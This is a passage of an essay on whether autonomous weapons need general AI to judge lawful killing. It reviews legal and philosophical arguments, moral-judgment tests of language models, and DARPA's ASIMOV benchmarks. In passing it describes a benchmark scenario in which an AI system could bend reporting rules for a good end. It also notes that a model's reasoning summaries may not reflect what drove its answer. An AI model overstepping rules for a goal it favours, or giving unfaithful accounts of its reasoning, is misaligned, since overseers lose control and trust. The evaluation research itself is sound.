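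Human Rights Watch also imagined a child who points a real gun at a robot. Shooting might be lawful, and the robot would have made no mistake about the facts. A human soldier might still think of his own children and try to capture the child instead. Better problem solving could help a machine find a way to do that, but would not by itself give it a reason to look for one. Compassion seems to matter most in a case like this. Schmitt answered that emotions also drive atrocities, and gave Rwanda and the Balkans as examples. He is right that emotion is an unreliable safeguard, but a machine would still have no substitute for the soldier's hesitation unless its designers had thought of the case beforehand.

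### Situations that nobody foresaw

Designers can't think of everything, which raises the frame problem. In AI research, the term originally meant the technical problem of telling a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. In the weapons debate, it usually means the broader difficulty of deciding which facts matter in an open-ended situation.

The drone above the courtyard, about to fire at the rocket launcher, could take account of the colour of the doors, the washing on a line, the time of day and a bell ringing two streets away. Nearly all of this is irrelevant, but if the bell belongs to a school, the street may be full of children in a minute. A programmer could add rules about school bells, market days and funerals, but she would never finish. The drone also could not check every fact and discard the irrelevant ones, because it would run out of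 time and would already need a way to identify which facts are irrelevant.

Human Rights Watch gave a similar example, in which an aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city as cars come and go and a school bus drives up. It cited experts who thought that a robot's incomplete grasp of its surroundings would inevitably lead to "faulty behavior".

This was a very good objection to software made of hand-written rules. It is weaker against trained networks, because they learn from examples which features tend to matter, so nobody has to list them. But a network may ignore a fact that never made a difference in its training, and give no sign of doing so. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. They mention the "naked soldier"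 cases from the ethics of war, in which a soldier has an enemy in his sights and sees that the man is bathing or enjoying the sun. The man is a lawful target, but some soldiers have found that they couldn't shoot. These cases show that something that matters can stop people even when they weren't looking for it.

People also misjudge unexpected situations. Schmitt recalls that in 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. When the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, the ship's computers correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. General intelligence was not enough to prevent either mistake. Whether it is necessary depends on how open-ended the situation is, and a city street probably comes closest to requiring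 it.

### Weighing deaths against military advantage

On proportionality, Schmitt thought machines could estimate civilian harm about as well as the methods armies already use, which rely heavily on algorithms. He was much less confident that they could assess military advantage, because it depends on the whole course of a war. A strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians gains more early in a conflict than when the enemy is already collapsing. In 2013 he thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind soon.

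His solution was to have people do most of the weighing in advance. They would set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for, say, an attack on a tank. The software could then raise the limit if the tank was part of a large formation, or adjust it according to whether the tank was heading towards the front or away from it. This is close to Arkin's table of permitted damage, with more variables.

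Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) answered that deciding to deploy a weapon isn't the same as deciding to attack. A commander who deploys it has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions about conditions that may change, and when the weapon fires, no person is judging that attack. This is correct, and it is a serious drawback of judging beforehand. It supports keeping a person involved at the moment of attack, but it doesn't show that strong AI would solve the problem.

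It's unclear how much strong AI would help, because general problem solving mainly improves predictions, and moral judgment requires deciding how much each predicted outcome counts. A brilliant machine might predict far better than any general how the loss of one launcher would affect the next day's fighting. But if it predicted that destroying the launcher would shorten the battle by two hours, it would still have to judge how many of the five people in the house next door could be killed for that gain. Greater intelligence wouldn't uncover the answer, because there is no hidden fact to find. The legal test is what a reasonable military commander would have done, and reasonable commanders differ. A machine could learn to give the answers such commanders usually give, perhaps without general intelligence.

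Human Rights Watch also wrote that many people would object to the idea that machines "could or should" make ethical determinations. Evidence about machines can help answer only whether they could, not whether they should.

### Weapons for empty places

Schmitt's main reply was that Human Rights Watch had confused two kinds of legal prohibition. The laws of war ban some weapons outright, such as biological weapons. They allow others, such as rifles, but ban certain uses of them, such as shooting a civilian. Even an autonomous weapon that couldn't tell a civilian from a soldier would be lawful in itself, he argued, if it had some intended use in which this didn't matter, such as an attack on tanks in a remote desert, or one launched from warships on the high seas, far from any shipping route. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War are a precedent. They were too inaccurate to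 hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was a crime, but an army could lawfully have used them against troops in the open desert.

If Schmitt is right, the first premise is false for attacks in areas without civilians, because there are no civilians whose intentions must be read. The people who launch the weapon would still have to keep it within those areas, and he accepted that such a weapon must have limits on its range, area or time of operation. Wood and Rebera similarly allow that an overwhelmed commander might hand over the whole process of finding and attacking targets to an opaque system, but only for incoming missiles and drones. In both cases people still make a judgment, but they make it well before the weapon fires.

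Human Rights Watch called these examples narrow hypotheticals. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, had also said that armies could use them lawfully against a military target in an empty desert. Armies went on to use them widely in populated places. This is a good reason to distrust armies' promises about where they will use a weapon, and perhaps to have a treaty. But it doesn't show that the weapon can't be used lawfully, which is the stronger claim *Losing Humanity* makes.

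Moral questions can arise in the desert too. A tank crew might climb out and wave a white cloth, or herders might cross land that the map shows as empty. Schmitt relied partly on another rule, which requires attackers to choose the means that will harm civilians least, if it's feasible and they lose no military advantage by using it. If a remotely piloted drone would do the job with less harm and no significant risk to its operator, using the autonomous weapon would be illegal. By the same reasoning, banning autonomous weapons could force an army to use a weapon that harms civilians more. Human Rights Watch expected that users would sometimes ignore the rule. Both predictions are plausible, and they are more about how armies would behave than about what machines can do.

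### Can morality be written down?

Most of these arguments could go out of date as machines improve. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought this was a general weakness of the existing objections, according to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), an exposition of their work.

They offered two objections of their own. *Should we stop killer robots* explains that these were prompted by the possibility that sufficiently advanced weapons might be morally superior to human beings, in which case the usual complaints would no longer apply.

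Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, began with the claim that nobody can codify morality. To codify it would mean capturing it in rules that a person with no moral sense could apply correctly in any situation. They pointed out that philosophers who agree on little else doubt that this is possible. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that no rule of conduct is free of exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, all we can do is study the situation and form a considered opinion. Kantians need judgment to describe what they are proposing to do before they can test it. The argument then runs:

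1. Moral judgment can't be reduced to rules that someone could apply without judgment.
2. Computers can only apply rules.
3. So computers can't make moral judgments.

The step about computers is weak because the meaning of "rules" changes there. A trained network follows fixed rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but these aren't moral rules that anyone wrote down or could usefully read. Networks can recognise faces even though nobody can write out instructions for recognising a friend's face. Morality might likewise be possible to learn from examples even if it is impossible to codify, and children presumably learn most of it that way.

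Wood and Rebera defend the older view that good judgment is a trained sensitivity to what a situation calls for. They say that if people could codify it, someone would probably have programmed it into machines already. That would explain why hand-written rules fall short, but it doesn't rule out a machine that acquires something similar by training. We would have to test machines to learn whether any has. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a robot able to tell combatants from noncombatants will sometimes make mistakes, and should therefore be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. If that worked, people could correct a machine's judgment without stating the principle it had violated.

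Whether strong AI is needed also depends on the standard machines must meet. *Losing Humanity* often compares them with a perceptive and humane soldier. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* takes up Arkin's lower standard of doing better than the average soldier. A machine could meet that standard and still fall well short of moral wisdom.

### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection from Purves and colleagues assumes the machine's answers are perfect. Their example is a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war because the enemy belongs to it. He attacks only lawful targets and never causes excessive harm, but he kills out of hatred. Most people would feel that something is wrong with what he does, even though he breaks no rule of war.

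A machine doesn't hate anyone, so the authors also describe a soldier who is a sociopath. He obeys the rules too, but the fact that his victims are human beings doesn't move him. The authors think we would be right to feel uneasy about sending him to war, and that a machine is like him. On the usual accounts, to act for a reason one must have beliefs and desires or take some fact to count in favour of the act. The authors argue that a machine can do neither, so it can't kill someone for the right reasons, however good its choice of target.

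This objection applies whether or not machines have strong AI. General problem solving doesn't imply consciousness or a capacity to care about reasons, and McGinnis warned against confusing human capabilities with human nature. A machine could apply the rules of war better than any lawyer and still, like the sociopath, be unable to care about reasons.

One answer is that bad motives reflect on the person and not on the act. The racist soldier is a worse man than a comrade who kills the same enemy with regret, but it's hard to see how his racism makes the killing worse for the enemy. Purves and colleagues reply that right intention has long been part of just war thinking, and that we care about a police officer's motives even when she is doing her official duty.

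Another answer is that the machine isn't the one acting. Nobody complains that a cruise missile lacks good intentions, because the people who launched it had intentions. The authors reply that a missile doesn't choose whom to kill. But Wood and Rebera deny that any machine decides or chooses; they hold that it executes processes. If so, it's a mistake to look for the machine's reasons, and the relevant reasons belong to whoever deployed it. That seems convincing for a weapon that attacks tanks in a desert, where its commander knows fairly well what it will do. It seems less convincing for a weapon that picks out individuals in a town, since the commander may have no reason for attacking any particular one of them.

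The objection also has some awkward consequences. Purves and colleagues accept that a landmine that could recognise children and not explode would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine doesn't, because it would select its victims. They also accept that sparing the children could outweigh this objection. The same reasoning counts against driverless cars, which most people welcome but which may have to "choose" between two pedestrians. The objection is weaker for cars because they aren't meant to kill anyone, but it still applies.

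For these reasons the authors don't argue for an absolute ban. They claim there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that a large enough improvement over human soldiers could outweigh it. Arkin could accept that and return to arguing about how many lives the machines would save. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal Res Publica, disputes even the objection in principle. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledged that critics have found it difficult to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him.

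### Does strong AI exist in 2026?

When *Losing Humanity* appeared, the premise that no machine has general human intelligence was safe. It is less secure now.

Wood and Rebera write that until 2022, most AI systems were narrow, meaning that people built them for a particular task. They say that since the chatbot ChatGPT launched in November of that year, interest has surged in more general systems that people use for many different tasks, especially large language models.

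McGinnis's definition of strong AI doesn't specify how many kinds of problem a machine must be able to solve, or how reliably, so whether such a model qualifies depends partly on how strictly one reads the definition. A model that did well at most written tasks but failed at some that people find easy would meet it only on a loose reading.

It is therefore unclear whether strong AI has arrived, and an argument can no longer rely on its absence as Human Rights Watch could in 2012. Even if a general model did qualify as strong AI, a weapon might not benefit right away. A drone with a jammed radio can't consult a model that runs in a data centre, and a smaller model on board may be much less capable.

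Proof that a machine can solve problems in general would also not show that it can make moral judgments. A machine that could work out the rules of any strange game would show that it can handle some kinds of novelty, which bears on the frame problem. But a game has a goal, and the player's only task is to reach it. A perfect score wouldn't show whether the machine would recognise the mother's fear, or how many of her neighbours' deaths it would accept to destroy a rocket launcher.

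## Language models tested on moral questions

Outside the military, researchers have tested machines' moral judgment more directly, by describing a situation in words and asking what someone should do. Most of these machines are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. One of them gave many sensible verdicts with very little general intelligence, which bears on Human Rights Watch's argument that lawful killing needs something like general human intelligence.

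### Delphi learns from examples

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, applied the bottom-up approach on a large scale. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team took a language model that could already answer commonsense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday life. Online workers supplied the original judgments and the team generated more from them with automatic rules, so the 1.7 million are not all separate human opinions. One rule turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the result as one to reject.

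A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The team wrote 259 such situations, varying the details to test whether the verdict changed when it should. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, while GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, got 75.4% at best.

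On the main test the team reported 92.8% for Delphi and 60.2% for GPT-3. That comparison flatters Delphi, because the two numbers come from different measures. Three online workers checked whether each of Delphi's free-text answers was plausible, and the majority decided. GPT-3's 60.2% is for choosing between fixed labels without having seen any examples. The like-for-like figures, in per cent, are closer:

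| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3 shown 30 examples | GPT-3 shown none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers found the free-text answer plausible | 92.8 | 82.8 | not tested |
| Chose correctly between good, bad and up to the individual | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 |
| Chose correctly between bad and not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 |

A program that ignored the question and always picked the most common label would have scored 66.1% on the last of these measures, higher than GPT-3 scored without examples. Delphi clearly learned something, but it was wrong about one time in five when it had to tell good actions from ones that are simply a matter of choice.

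### Verdicts that changed for no reason

Delphi's mistakes are more informative than its score. It labelled practising the drums acceptable at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay. It labelled genocide wrong, but not when the prompt added that it would create jobs. Jiang and colleagues reported these mistakes themselves, and suggested that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions could reverse the model's judgment of a terrible one.

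Members of the public found more questionable answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. The website had a disclaimer within days of the launch, and soon afterwards users had to agree to terms before asking a question.

Some errors came from the people who supplied the judgments. Delphi's makers acknowledged that it mostly reflected American social expectations. It rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. Other cases have no obvious right answer to test against. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions running a red light in an emergency and stealing money to feed hungry children.

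A more basic criticism is that Delphi was never making moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that the project confused descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe is right, with normative ethics, which concerns what is right. A collection of people's opinions might be useful for description, but users who are given a verdict on a new case are being told what to think about it. Jiang and colleagues replied that people should read Delphi's output like an opinion survey, which reports moral beliefs without endorsing them, and they opposed using Delphi as a moral authority. The journal version of their work appeared in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

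The difference between predicting opinion and judging is less clear for a weapon than for an adviser, because the legal test for proportionality is what a reasonable commander would have done. But the majority view of Delphi's online workers is a poor substitute for the judgment of such commanders, and a program trained on real commanders' judgments would also learn any mistakes they share.

### People who preferred the machine's explanations

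Later researchers turned to general-purpose models and asked people to rate their answers. The idea goes back to Allen and colleagues, who proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. A machine could fail this test because its answers were more moral than a person's, so they added a comparative version. In this version, a judge compares answers to moral questions from a machine and a person, without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral.

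Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They gave GPT-4 the same question and a length limit, and used its first response. Five of the acts were moral violations, such as robbing a man at gunpoint. The other five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, only broke a convention.

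The final sample was 286 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They compared the ten pairs on ten qualities. For each quality, the researchers subtracted the number of times a participant chose GPT-4 from the number of times she chose the student, so scores ran from −10 to +10 and negative scores favored GPT-4. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement with the answer, and −1 for virtue and for trustworthiness. Neither source was judged more compassionate. A score of −2 could mean choosing GPT-4 six times and the student four, so the preference was consistent but modest.

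Only seven participants had suspected a machine before the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair. Once told, 80.1% of participants correctly identified the computer's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues thought the higher quality of GPT-4's answers might have helped participants identify them, but about 70% of participants mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were a quarter longer on average.

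This experiment provides little evidence about difficult judgments. Armed robbery is obviously wrong, so participants were mostly comparing how well each answer explained what they already believed. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

Danica Dillion, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, and her colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, a harder test. They took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked 900 people to rate the model's advice against his. People rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In an earlier part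 of the same work, people slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary participants.

The column's dilemmas are real and often hard, so using them avoids one objection to the study by Aharoni and colleagues. Dillion's group claimed that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be somewhat skeptical of such investigations because the column's questions are so difficult.

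### Good ratings and good judgment

Raters have only a model's answer to go on when they judge its moral advice, and a fluent, well-organised answer is easier to agree with. Similarly, a patient can tell how clearly a doctor explains a diagnosis but not whether it is right. A later test may settle the diagnosis, but no test will settle whether moral advice was right. Aharoni and colleagues worried that models might produce persuasive moral talk without any regard for whether it was true.

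People's ratings of moral advice are some evidence of its quality. If 900 people read two pieces of advice on a hard question and mostly prefer one, it probably mentions things they consider important. Philosophers, too, can check a moral view only by thinking it over and discussing it with others. But a rater who sees one answer can't know whether the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been phrased differently.

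Researchers at the Wharton business school tried to control for style by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate before it answered 20 of his published questions. They also recruited a panel of ethics experts as raters. People were sceptical of machine advice at first, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that they trusted it more as they saw more of it. If the advice were unsound, this familiarity would make people less likely to notice. A commander who had watched a targeting system give sensible answers all month might likewise be less likely to notice a bad one.

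### A stronger pull towards doing nothing

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave several models moral dilemmas and looked for two kinds of bias. The first is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. This bias was stronger in the models than in people, and this held across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

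Whether this bias towards inaction would make a weapon hold its fire depends on how its designers set up the choice. Software with this bias would tend not to launch a missile, but if the missile were already on its way and the software had to decide whether to abort, it would tend to let the missile kill the people below. Cheung and colleagues did not test weapons, so this is only a reason for caution. *OMIT the Action*, a paper from October 2026, addresses how to measure omission bias in a way that doesn't depend on framing.

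Based on their results, Maier told PsyPost that people shouldn't rely uncritically on advice from language models, because answers that seem compelling may not be any sounder than others. He had studies like Dillion's in mind.

### One dilemma in two wordings

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models' verdicts depended on whether the natural answer to the question was "yes" or "no". People's answers did not show this bias.

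Suppose that a river is about to flood a town and drown five people. An engineer can open a gate that will send the water over a farm instead, where it will drown one person. The researchers ask a model one of two questions:

- Do you approve of opening the gate?
- Do you oppose opening the gate?

Someone who answers "no" to the approval question should normally answer "yes" when asked whether they oppose opening the gate, unless they have no view. A model that answers "no" to both questions has rejected opening the gate and then declined to oppose it.

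Models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers repeat each question many times and count. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to separate a model's view from the effect of the wording. Let p₁ be the share of answers that favour opening the gate when the question is about approval, which means the share of "yes" answers. Let p₂ be the share that favour opening it when the question is about opposition, which means the share of "no" answers. Then

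z = p₁ + p₂ − 1

estimates the model's view, from −1 (never open the gate) to +1 (always open it), and

b = p₁ − p₂

measures the pull of the wording, where a negative number is a pull towards "no".

With some invented results, suppose that the model answers "yes" to the approval question 20 times out of 100 and "no" to the opposition question 70 times out of 100. Then p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.70, so

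z = 0.20 + 0.70 − 1 = −0.10

b = 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50

The model leans very slightly against opening the gate, but the wording of the question affects its answers much more than that leaning does. Even with the answers recorded correctly, a tester who asked only about approval would report that the model rejects the sacrifice 80% of the time, while one who asked only about opposition would report that it accepts the sacrifice 70% of the time.

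### The same bias in models from 2026

Huang used a refined version of this method on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including two released in 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. He tested 23 combinations of model and reasoning level on 20 established dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. Every combination showed at least one measurable bias from the form of the question.

The largest effect was in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended reasoning switched off. When "yes" was listed first, its average b was −0.91, so it must have answered "no" to each question at least 91% of the time. Huang flagged this figure because fewer answers were readable than planned. The effect came partly from the word "no" and partly from the order of the options. With "no" listed first, b would have been about −0.49.

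GPT-5.6-Luna looked much better at its lowest reasoning setting, with b near zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. The model tended to pick whichever label meant the affirmative answer, with a pull of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The ordinary comparison of two wordings did not reveal this tendency at all, so a laboratory that relied on that check could get a good result and draw the wrong conclusion about its model.

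More reasoning usually reduced the largest effects but did not remove them all. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting had only small biases of every kind. But newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones, nor were larger models consistently less biased than smaller ones.

Huang also found that the models' judgments were more consistent than their yes-or-no answers suggested. When he let them state a decision in their own words, they chose one course of action in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses, and two other models used to classify those responses almost always identified the same course. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of how acceptable each course was. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from requiring a one-word answer.

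That is encouraging for designers, who could ask for a graded judgment instead. A weapon still has to fire or not fire, so people would have to set the grade at which it fires, much as they set Arkin's certainty threshold. The wording mattered most in dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. When a model leaned heavily one way, it gave the same verdict however Huang worded the question. Many proportionality decisions are close, with serious reasons on both sides, and in those cases an irrelevant phrase could determine whether people die.

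These dilemmas are well known, so the models' training data may have included them. Huang's results also concern consistency, which is a minimum requirement, because a model that approved of every atrocity, however the question was worded, would pass his test.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) instead grades how a model reaches its conclusion. 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote marking schemes for 1,000 situations. In some situations, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, the model has to act by itself. One describes a research system that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

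Each marking scheme lists at least 20 items that good reasoning about that situation should include or avoid, and the schemes contain 23,018 items in total. The experts weighted each item from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). The largest group of items covers whether the model's response identifies the relevant considerations. Others cover how it weighs them against one another and whether its advice is useful and harmless. A response earns credit for the good items it includes and loses credit for the bad ones.

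Most of these dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so the marking schemes must not favour a particular conclusion. To check this, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for 30 of the cases, and another group wrote equally careful reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the test does not simply reward agreement with its makers. But experts writing about 500 words got little more than half marks. The scoring seems to reward covering many points, so someone who went straight to the decisive consideration could do badly. *MoReBench* has a second score that corrects for length, partly because longer answers have more chances to earn credit.

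The tested models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Neither their size nor their results on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well they reasoned about morality. They also did better with some ethical theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total happiness it produces, and Kant's ethics of duty.

A language model marked the responses, because marking thousands by hand would be slow and costly. It scored about 76 out of 100 against human markers on a standard measure of accuracy, so it could have made a fair number of mistakes. The main scores also depend on the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. For models such as GPT-5, outsiders usually see only a summary of this reasoning. The summary may not match what led to the answer, just as a soldier who fired in panic can give excellent reasons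 for the shot afterwards.

### Performance and competence

A model might advise a nurse to tell a patient about a medication error because the patient needs to know what happened to her body. Or it might give the same advice because nurses who hide errors are usually villains in the text it learned from. One answer isn't enough to determine which reason applies. Testing the model on a case where the nurse waited an hour because the patient was still in surgery would show the difference, since a model that had learned only the familiar story might condemn the nurse anyway.

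Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) name this distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, argues that evaluators should test for competence because it helps in predicting what a model will do and in judging how far the public should trust it. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant.

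*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, also criticizes existing tests for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. Matching is evidence of performance. One way to look for competence is to check that the verdict stays the same when irrelevant facts change, and that it changes when relevant facts do. Delphi did well when someone endangered a child near the bear, but failed when the drummer started fifteen minutes later. The order in which Huang listed "yes" and "no" was clearly irrelevant, but it still changed several models' answers.

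Wording and omission bias affect people too, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine never slip in this way. Competence in this sense is also a weaker requirement than that of Purves and colleagues, who hold that whoever kills must act for the right reasons. Their law-abiding sociopath could be competent, because he takes account of who is a civilian and how many will die, although he doesn't care about any of them. So a machine might become competent and still be open to their objection, and whether anyone could blame it would be a separate question.

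### Whether this weakens the strong AI argument

On one reading, these experiments suggest that moral judgment need not wait for strong AI. Delphi did little besides produce short verdicts, yet it sorted most everyday situations as people do and often changed its verdict correctly when the context changed. It should have done far worse if every kind of moral judgment required general intelligence. The *MoReBench* results are also consistent with this reading. Models that were better at general problem-solving were not reliably better at moral reasoning, so the two abilities seem to be partly separate.

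Defenders of the strong AI argument can use the same experiments to argue that Delphi did well where hardly any judgment was needed and failed in ways no sensible adult would, which suggests that it had learned which phrases go with approval. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but they are also much more general than Delphi, so their success can't show that generality is unnecessary. It may even suggest that generality is necessary, since Claude Opus 5 was least affected by wording when it reasoned the most.

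The case against the strong AI argument is convincing for familiar situations with a widely accepted answer. A narrow system could probably learn that nobody should shoot a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands in surrender. The case is much less convincing for unfamiliar or closely balanced situations, where there are fewer tests and the models are less consistent. Human Rights Watch was mostly worried about situations like these.

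All of these studies also gave the machine a written description, for which somebody had already decided what to mention. A drone above the courtyard would have only a few seconds of video of a moving figure.

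## DARPA's ASIMOV programme and tests in military settings

A more realistic test would run a weapon's software in a simulated scene and record what it did. In January 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense, asked for proposals to build tests like this. It named the programme ASIMOV, after the author of the three laws of robotics. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets out DARPA's aim of measuring numerically how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given weapon is to act in it.

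ASIMOV builds benchmarks rather than weapons, other autonomous systems or the algorithms for them, and its contractors have to try out their tests on existing software. If the programme succeeded completely, armies would have a way to compare weapons, but no weapon's judgment would improve as a result.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel on operations. This definition covers the values that guide soldiers in practice, which may differ from those that should guide them. DARPA narrows the definition by tying the benchmarks to military doctrine, the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

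The contractors start from the Department of Defense's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle down into attributes, then behaviours, and finally things that software can record, such as whether the weapon identified its target correctly or could break off an attack. A weapon then gets an "autonomy readiness level" for each principle. DARPA based these levels on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s.

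The plan has two phases of 12 months each. In the first, contractors design a benchmark and try it in simulation. The second adds harder cases, such as enemies who feign protected status and orders that create dilemmas under the laws of war. DARPA set these targets:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios the benchmark can measure | 80% | 95% |
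| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage | None | To be decided |

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to have a language model vary scenarios until they became ethically harder, while CoVar promised "a new mathematics of ethics". Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, said that international discussion had been too general and that his team wanted to evaluate particular weapons, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

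T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

Some of the contractors also make weapons. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that this sounded like a satirical newspaper headline. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told the magazine that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. On that view, even a failure would be worth the money DARPA requested ($5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025), provided that people outside the Pentagon could read about it.

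### What has come out

DARPA promised that the work would be public, although its solicitation had warned contractors that they should expect to need permission before publishing. The programme's official page, *ASIMOV*, describes its aims but gives no results. There appears to be no public evaluation of the programme and no official statement of its status in 2026.

Two technical papers probably came out of ASIMOV. *REBAR*, by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kitware, acknowledges DARPA's funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's five principles and readiness levels. Duality AI (2025), which supplied the simulator, had also announced that it was working with Kitware on the programme. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, by Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales, received Department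 of Defense funding.

### Scoring a simulated drone

Diller and colleagues report a score for each system, which reflects the difficulty of the tasks it passed, and a confidence, which is the share of tasks it passed.

Their example has three tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. The system's score on each run is the lowest difficulty among the tasks it passes. On the first run it passes all three, so its score is 30 and its confidence is 100%. On the second run it fails the easiest task, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%. Averaged over both runs, the score is 40 and the confidence is about 83%.

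So failing the easiest task raised the score from 30 to 50. Diller and colleagues keep the confidence figure separate so that failures remain visible, but a manufacturer who quoted only the score could make a worse performance look better.

Their difficulty ratings have a similar problem. For spotting vehicles, they rate the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude separately, and use the lowest rating. This is cautious, because a system can't earn credit for a hard test when only one thing about it was hard. But under their sample table, a test with the drone at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog would score only 10 out of 100 for difficulty if it wasn't raining. The ratings also measure how hard it is to see, so the man running towards the rocket launcher on a clear day at noon would count as an easy case, even though it is hard to tell what he intends.

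The group tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. They ran 215 set-ups, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and the number of civilians and their distance from the target. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders nearby, even in set-ups rated low in difficulty. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

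This result is useful because it separates recognising civilians from taking them into account. But an engineer could have predicted the failure by reading the rules for marking a target, which concern how certain the drone is of what it has seen and don't mention bystanders. The benchmark would be more valuable for testing a trained network, which has no readable rules to check.

### What would count as a correct answer

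To score moral judgment, testers need a set of scenarios, a standard of correct action for each, and a way to handle disagreement among experts about the standard.

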